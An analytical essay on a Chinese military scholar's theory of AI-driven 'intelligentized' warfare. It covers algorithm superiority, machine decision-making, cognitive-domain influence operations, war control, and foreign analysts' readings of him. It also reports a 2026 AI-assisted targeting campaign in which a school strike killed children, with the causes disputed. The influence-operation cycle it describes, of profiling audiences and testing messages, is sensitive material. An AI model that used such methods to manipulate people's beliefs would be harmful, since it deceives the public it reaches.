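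Striking first has a different logic, which the American economist Thomas Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in 1960. Both sides may prefer peace, yet each may attack because it believes the other is about to. Forces that can survive a first strike ease this fear because an attacker gains less by going first.

Xu and Yang also expect unmanned weapons to make wars easier to start, because the weapons are relatively cheap and reduce an army's casualties. Unmanned vehicles also make reconnaissance harder to distinguish from attack, so an opponent could mistake a scouting mission for the start of a war.

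Chinese scholars disagreed that year about whether the danger extends to nuclear weapons. Jia and Wang thought nuclear deterrence would remain stable. Huang Zhong (2020), in *智能武器*, expected a country that leads in military AI to become more willing to use or threaten nuclear weapons, and a country facing defeat to turn to tactical ones. Jia and Wang's view is persuasive as long as each side can hide enough weapons to retaliate, for example on submarines. Even then, a government that is quickly losing a conventional war may be tempted to escalate, as Huang expected.

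### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a practical test of speed. In November 2026, *Newsweek* reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds.

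The average does not measure how long each decision took. Twenty teams working in parallel could each have spent nearly half an hour on a target, and planners may have chosen many targets before the war. The figure is good evidence that an army using AI can strike on a very large scale. It is weaker evidence that the army can make individual decisions as quickly as extreme operations require, and it does not test Li's algorithm game.

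One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *Newsweek* reported that press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. In September, *Outlook India* reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. *The Next Web* reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

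The proposed causes have different implications for Li's theory. If the intelligence was out of date, a faster algorithm would only have passed on the error sooner. If officers ignored warnings, the failure was human, although the rapid pace of strikes may have left them less time to consider them. In either case, waiting to check the target would have had little downside, because a school does not move. Speed is most valuable against targets that can escape or shoot back, and an army that attacks fixed targets at the same pace risks errors for little benefit.

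### Opinion as the main battlefield

On 17 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Li published an article that describes the essence of the war as "cognitive domain operations" (认知域作战) and predicts that the cognitive domain will be the main battlefield of future wars. He defines these operations as the combined use of military, political, economic, legal, psychological and media means to change what a target believes, and so what it decides and does.

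Li lists four features of the contest over opinion. One is that it is political, because national leaders compete to define the war. Li thinks a successful narrative may bring greater strategic gains than firepower or captured territory. He writes that Vladimir Putin's speeches were decisive in giving Russia a positive and tough image, and that many people had underestimated the worldwide effect of Zelensky's statements.

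Operations to shape opinion are offensive, because the first account of an event tends to stick. Li calls this the "premiere effect" and compares it to white cloth that is hard to bleach once dyed black. The side that speaks first and forcefully can set the terms in which others discuss the war.

Cognitive operations also blur the boundary between peace and war, since they begin before the shooting and continue after it. Li describes a cycle in which planners divide the public into audiences, profile them, tailor a message, test it, measure its effect and improve it. In his less technical examples from Ukraine, he says both sides released information selectively, so their supporters reached opposite conclusions about the fighting. He also says Russia almost never published videos of dead Ukrainian soldiers because it did not want to anger Ukrainians.

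The remaining feature is technological invention. Li says AI, big data, brain science and neuroscience strongly support efforts to guide or overturn what people think. Attackers try to break through a target's logic, emotions and will, while defenders build a kind of mental immune system. His main example is a video of a father's tearful farewell to his daughter, which Western social media users took to show a Ukrainian about to fight the Russians. Li says the man was a pro-Russian from eastern Ukraine and that selective editing had changed the scene's meaning.

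None of this required AI. The day before Li's article appeared, hackers had spread a deepfake, an AI-made fake video, in which Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. The video was crude, and Zelensky quickly denied it. At that stage of the war, leaders' speeches and real footage with misleading captions mattered far more than synthetic media.

Li's judgment of Russia's performance was also too generous. On 2 March the United Nations General Assembly had condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, found that Russia's story of rescuing an oppressed population worked at home but, unlike in 2014, failed to sway international opinion. He credits the United States with weakening that story in advance by publishing secret intelligence about Putin's plans. This supports Li's point about speaking first, although in this case the early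 message was accurate.

Takagi rejects the larger claim that opinion is the main battlefield. Public sympathy helped Ukraine get weapons, but troops with drones and anti-tank missiles defended Kyiv, and Ukraine could not recover its lost territory through persuasion alone. He concludes that cognitive warfare cannot win a war by itself.

### Whether the 2022 article changes the theory

Li had included the cognitive domain in his definition of intelligentized warfare since 2018, so its appearance in 2022 was consistent with his earlier view. Other analysts also place it near the centre of the concept. In *New Tech, New Concepts*, Takagi describes intelligentized warfare as an innovative concept focused on human cognition and says few studies examine that aspect.

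Li's explanation of victory changed between 2019 and 2022. In the 2019 account, the side with better algorithms and more capable machines wins. In the 2022 account, the winner is the side that tells a more persuasive story and tells it first. The later article does not mention the algorithm game, the cloud brain or machines as the main fighters. Both accounts favor moving first, and the cycle of profiling and testing audiences could become a contest of algorithms if software ran it. Li does not make that connection, so the article extends his theory to a new field without explaining how the two accounts fit together.

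Kazumi Naganuma's *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴* (2025) gives reason to doubt that cognitive operations are specific to the age of AI. PLA Daily published an article on the cognitive domain of informatized war in 2003, and the term "cognitive domain operations" appeared in the newspaper around 2015. Naganuma finds that PLA writers want these operations to subdue an opponent without fighting, or to make victory certain with little fighting. The second aim gives cognitive operations a supporting role in a military campaign, which is more modest than Li's "main battlefield".

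His study of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, when she was speaker of the US House of Representatives, shows that role in practice. Taiwan's defence ministry counted 272 pieces of disinformation from the Chinese side between 1 August and midday on 8 August, 31 before China's military exercises and 241 during them. Almost half the total aimed to unsettle soldiers and civilians. For example, China's Eastern Theater Command published a photograph of a Chinese sailor watching a Taiwanese frigate near the coast, and Taiwanese fact-checkers found signs of manipulation in it.

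The timing supports Li's view that such operations start before military action and continue during it. But the ministry was a party to the dispute, and it counted messages without measuring whether they changed anyone's beliefs.

Naganuma also reports that differences between Beijing Mandarin and the language people use in Taiwan exposed some of the messages, which helped Taiwan to recognise the campaign in 2022. He expects the operations to become much harder to counter if the PLA uses generative AI to write convincingly in other languages or to make persuasive deepfakes. PLA writers have more ambitious plans for brain-computer interfaces and drugs that act on the nervous system, but these are a more distant prospect than fluent text, and some of their colleagues doubt that brain science will yield usable weapons soon.

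## How foreign analysts have read him

Bill Gertz introduced Li's January essay to American readers in The Washington Times on 30 January 2019. He presented it as an outline of how the PLA "plans" to use AI, although it was one scholar's forecast and not a government programme. Later in the column he wrote that China plans to win wars by shifting from systems confrontation to a competition of algorithms, and that the PLA is developing "extreme operations". He also made a minor error in dating the essay to 19 January, where Eastwood, Iida, and Wang and Dotson all give the 15th.

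The sentences Gertz quotes do not support that reading. Li writes about "the force that enjoys algorithm superiority", which could belong to any country, and a year earlier he had named the United States as the front-runner. Li also uses the term "war-winning mechanism" for the process by which any side wins a certain kind of war, whereas Gertz calls AI itself a "war-winning mechanism" for China, as if the term meant a weapon one country could own.

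English translations also dropped all or part of a qualification in Li's sentence about winning before the fighting starts. The Chinese edition of Wang and Dotson's article quotes the sentence with the words 甚至可 ("may even"). In Gertz's English version, the side with better algorithms achieves this aim, with no qualification. Eastwood's version keeps "can" but omits "even". Li apparently presented victory before battle as the most that better algorithms might bring, but English readers were given it as the normal result.

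### Eastwood's theory in progress

Two weeks after Gertz, Brent Eastwood, a former American infantry officer, treated the same essay as unfinished theory in an article for the Jamestown Foundation. He wrote that most Chinese military research on AI went into hardware such as robotic tanks, drones and submarines. He wanted to know whether anyone was developing tactics for using it, and Li was one of his examples. He called the algorithm game "curious" and the cloud brain "aspirational", and thought capabilities like the cloud brain might be "many decades away".

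That estimate now looks too long for part of what Li described. AI has advanced quickly since 2019, and the PLA is already building software that advises commanders. Eastwood's doubt is more plausible for a single network that directs a whole force under attack.

Eastwood also says Li built on "cognitive confrontation" (认知对抗), an idea Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning described in 2018. In it, each side tries to understand the battlefield better and to damage the other's understanding of it. Eastwood cites no passage where Li mentions Shen and Zhang. The ideas are only partly similar, since Shen and Zhang put more weight on confusing the enemy, while Li's algorithms mainly improve a side's own understanding of the battlefield.

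Eastwood's conclusion in his Jamestown Foundation article was bolder than his analysis. He wrote that Chinese theorists were creating "an underlying strategic doctrine" and that the PLA would have an obvious advantage if it could put this into practice. *Intelligent Warfare Devp in China* (2019), from the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, repeated the passage almost word for word. A journal of Taiwan's defence ministry printed a translation of Eastwood's article in August 2019 and of Wang and Dotson's the next month. Another Indian summary, CCAS's *China-PLA*, kept Wang and Dotson's suggestion that Li was helping to build a framework for doctrine but left out their warning that no formal doctrine contained his ideas. These Indian and Taiwanese publications were repeating two articles from one American newsletter, so they don't show that analysts in several countries reached the same view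 of Li independently.

### Wang and Dotson on war control

Howard Wang and John Dotson followed up on Eastwood's article in April 2019. They suggested that the PLA might want algorithm superiority for "war control" (战争控制), the idea that a state can regulate a war's intensity and scope precisely enough to serve its political aims.

Their starting point is the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. The Academy of Military Science had not revised the book since 2001, and foreign specialists examine each edition so closely that the Federation of American Scientists posted the Chinese text online, as it explains in Federation of American Scientists' *China’s Science of Military Strategy (2013)*. In Wang and Dotson's summary, the book requires China to keep a modern war within four limits. The conflict must not:

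- escalate until it threatens the survival of the state;
- cause a crisis at home and a crisis abroad at the same time;
- do fundamental damage to the national economy;
- keep the country from reaching its strategic development goals.

Wang and Dotson think Chinese theory allows considerable risk within these limits, including deliberate escalation to get what China wants, provided it is done with great precision. But all four limits concern harm to China. The opposing government has its own limits, and once China crosses one, the war may grow even if Beijing does not want it to.

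Wang and Dotson found in a *PLA Daily* article of April 2014 that the PLA wants to control the enemy as well as its own troops. A commander with one-way control directs only his own troops, while one with two-way control also attacks the enemy's weapons and information systems to limit its choices. For example, if he destroys its long-range missiles, it can no longer escalate by firing them. As the battle changes, he must make decisions almost instantly and be able to switch scattered units between attack and defence. The enemy tries to do the same to him, and PLA writers expect the side with the better technology to succeed.

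Wang and Dotson judge that no human commander could direct every operation precisely and also know what the opponent intends and how it will react. They then introduce Li because he promises fast and accurate prediction and expects machines to take over some decisions.

| Step in the argument | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| A war must stay within four limits | Academy of Military Science, 2013 |
| That requires control over the enemy's choices as well as one's own forces | *PLA Daily*, 2014 |
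| Human commanders cannot manage this | Wang and Dotson |
| Better algorithms will predict the battle, and machines will make some decisions | Li, 2019 |
| Such algorithms could make war control possible | Wang and Dotson |

Wang and Dotson write that strategists such as Li evidently believe AI can provide two-way control. None of the passages they quote from him mentions escalation or limits on a war. He comes closest in a claim, quoted by Eastwood, that quantum computing could produce plans that keep disrupting the enemy's moves. Li worked at a centre for war and crisis response, so an interest in war control would be natural. But Chinese officers had already written about it for years when CNAS's *War Control* surveyed their work in 2017, two years before Li's essays. The link between war control and Li's theory is best treated as a hypothesis about how the PLA could use the theory.

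The hypothesis is useful but has a serious gap, because Li and the theorists of war control need different kinds of prediction. Li's algorithms forecast a battle from sensor data. To control a war, a commander must forecast what a foreign cabinet will do after losing a ship or a city's power supply. Cabinets deliberate in secret, there are few comparable cases to learn from, and ministers may not know their own breaking point until they reach it. These forecasts must also be very accurate. If each of ten escalating moves independently had a 95 per cent chance of staying within the limits, all ten would do so only about 60 per cent of the time.

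Two-way control can also defeat its own purpose. An attack on an enemy's command network makes it harder for its forces to act together, but it may also stop its leaders from ordering a ceasefire or seeing that the attack was limited. Li's extreme operations would make this worse because they depend on surprise and leave the other side little time to interpret a signal. Many Chinese experts also worry about escalation. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's CSET, reports that the experts whose work it examined fear that untrustworthy AI could start or widen a war, and doubt that the PLA tests its systems well enough.

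Wang and Dotson cite Western critics who find Chinese writing on war control overconfident. They describe both war control and the algorithm game as theoretical, and as far as they knew, neither was part of formal doctrine. They still infer from Li's position and the official outlets that published him that such ideas were taking shape among the PLA's doctrine writers. That is possible, but his position and those outlets are not enough to establish it.

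### How representative he is

Iida Masafumi of NIDS gave the most careful reading, in a paper published in Japanese in 2020 and in English in 2022. He read both of Li's essays in Chinese and compared them with dozens of other articles. Like some of the other writers, Li sees a sharp break between informatized and intelligentized war, and he would leave more decisions to machines than most of them would.

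Iida also explains the disagreement by the writers' differing expectations of how fast AI would improve. He found nobody in the PLA who thought it would matter little. Those who expected it to match or surpass human intelligence fairly soon foresaw a new form of war, while those who expected it to remain an aid to people foresaw an improved version of present-day war. If he is right, Li's boldest proposal, to let neural networks make strategic decisions, depends more on a technical forecast than on a military theory. Rapid progress since 2019 makes that forecast more credible, but it does not settle whether an army should hand over such decisions once it can.

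Other writers shared several more of Li's ideas. In January 2020 Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen described a "command brain" (指挥大脑) that would fuse human and machine judgment, similar to Li's cloud brain. A month later three other writers in *PLA Daily* recommended miniature drones for assassination, spying and scouting, similar to the beetle-sized killer drone Li had imagined.

The "command brain" article can also easily mislead foreign analysts who read it alone into thinking that Xu and Yang champion machine command. It was about what changes in intelligentized war. One week earlier, Xu and Yang had published a companion piece with Fu Wanjuan about what does not change, and Iida cites that piece for its emphasis on the human role.

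The American research organisation CNA cites Li by name in its survey of 52 articles, for his January essay and another *PLA Daily* article of 2 April 2019. CNA concluded that Chinese writers were still debating the nature and effects of intelligent warfare, and that the PLA would adopt AI while it worked out how best to use it. Li's inclusion in the survey makes him a participant in this debate, but not necessarily a leader of it.

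Koichiro Takagi's *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses a larger sample from a shorter period, about 370 *PLA Daily* articles from 2023. The sample is better evidence of the newspaper's tone that year than of the influence of an essay published four years earlier. The answer to the question in his title can also change as AI improves, because hopes that were too high for the AI of 2023 may be reasonable for later systems.

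The largest count of articles so far is evidence against Li's view of command, though Jaehwan Lim, the political scientist in Tokyo who made it, does not mention Li. Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim 2026) reports that articles reserving the final decision or responsibility for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

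Most of that rise comes from the growing number of articles on the subject. Articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems increased from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and the share of them that affirm human authority rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Lim searched for keywords and nearby phrases, so the count can miss articles that make the point in unusual words. Even so, the newspaper that printed Li's forecast that strategic decisions would be made without people has affirmed human authority increasingly often since then.

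Li's own university published the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which discusses intelligentized warfare, but this does not show that his ideas became official. The Academy of Military Science produced the 2013 edition, so differences between the two books may reflect differences between the institutions as well as a change of mind. Both books are authoritative works for study, not orders to the troops. Xi's 2017 call and the 2019 white paper are also more obvious reasons for the 2020 edition to cover the subject than an essay by Li.

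Iida expected that if the debate ever converged, a future white paper or Party congress report would show it more clearly. In his report to the October 2022 congress, Xi told the PLA to study the characteristics and laws of "informatized and intelligent warfare". By using both terms, he left open whether one replaces the other, which Li and his critics disagree about.

### What open writing can prove

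The PLA's recent past provides the best argument for reading officers like Li. A June 2020 analysis in War on the Rocks compares the 2019 white paper with the 2002 one, which announced that war was developing towards informatization. A lively debate among military writers followed in the early 2000s and produced the theory and doctrine of informatized war, which centres on control of information. A foreign analyst who had followed that debate would have learned early how the PLA meant to fight.

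The analyst would also have read many proposals that led nowhere, with no sure way to tell at the time which ones those were. The precedent is a reason to follow the whole debate rather than to treat one essay, however striking, as future doctrine.

China does not publish its operational doctrine, including the joint operations outline that the PLA adopted on a trial basis in November 2020. A formal document containing Li's ideas could therefore exist without Wang and Dotson knowing, and the lack of a public one does not prove either way whether it does.

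Lim distinguishes between a single article in *PLA Daily* and a position the paper repeats for years. The paper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and nothing appears there without authorisation, so an article cannot reveal what officers privately believe. Repeating a position, however, publicly commits the institution to it. By that standard, the institution has committed itself to human command but not to Li's strategic neural network, an idea that editors once allowed into print.

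Writers also have reasons to exaggerate. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI* reports that Chinese experts often cite their country's gap with the United States to justify faster work on AI weapons. Li did this in 2018 when he warned of a technological generation gap. American writers cite articles like his as evidence of Chinese ambition, so a bold, unproven forecast can help justify spending in both countries.

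The newspaper's omissions are also evidence, though they are hard to interpret. In January 2026 China announced investigations of two top generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, which left the Central Military Commission with two of its seven members. Lim argues that such purges encourage frightened officers to send up false reports, which would then corrupt any AI trained on them. He found some 340 articles on AI and the quality of its data, and a growing number on fabricated data, but none that connected the problem to the purges. Perhaps officers have not noticed the connection, or perhaps no one is allowed to print it. Either way, the omission matters for Li's argument, because algorithm superiority depends on accurate data, and a cloud brain would collect much of its data from the units with the most to hide.

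The PLA's procurement records are a better guide to its intentions than essays are. Lim describes a March 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who examined thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They found the PLA prototyping AI for targeting, cyber operations, submarine tracking and decision support. They suggest that China's leaders, who do not fully trust their chain of command, may want such tools to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

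That motive does not appear in the accounts of Li's essays, where machines take over because they are faster and more precise. It could still do more than any theory of victory to bring the PLA closer to his digital staff officer. A procurement request can show that the PLA wants software to advise a commander, but not whether the commander will feel free to reject the advice.
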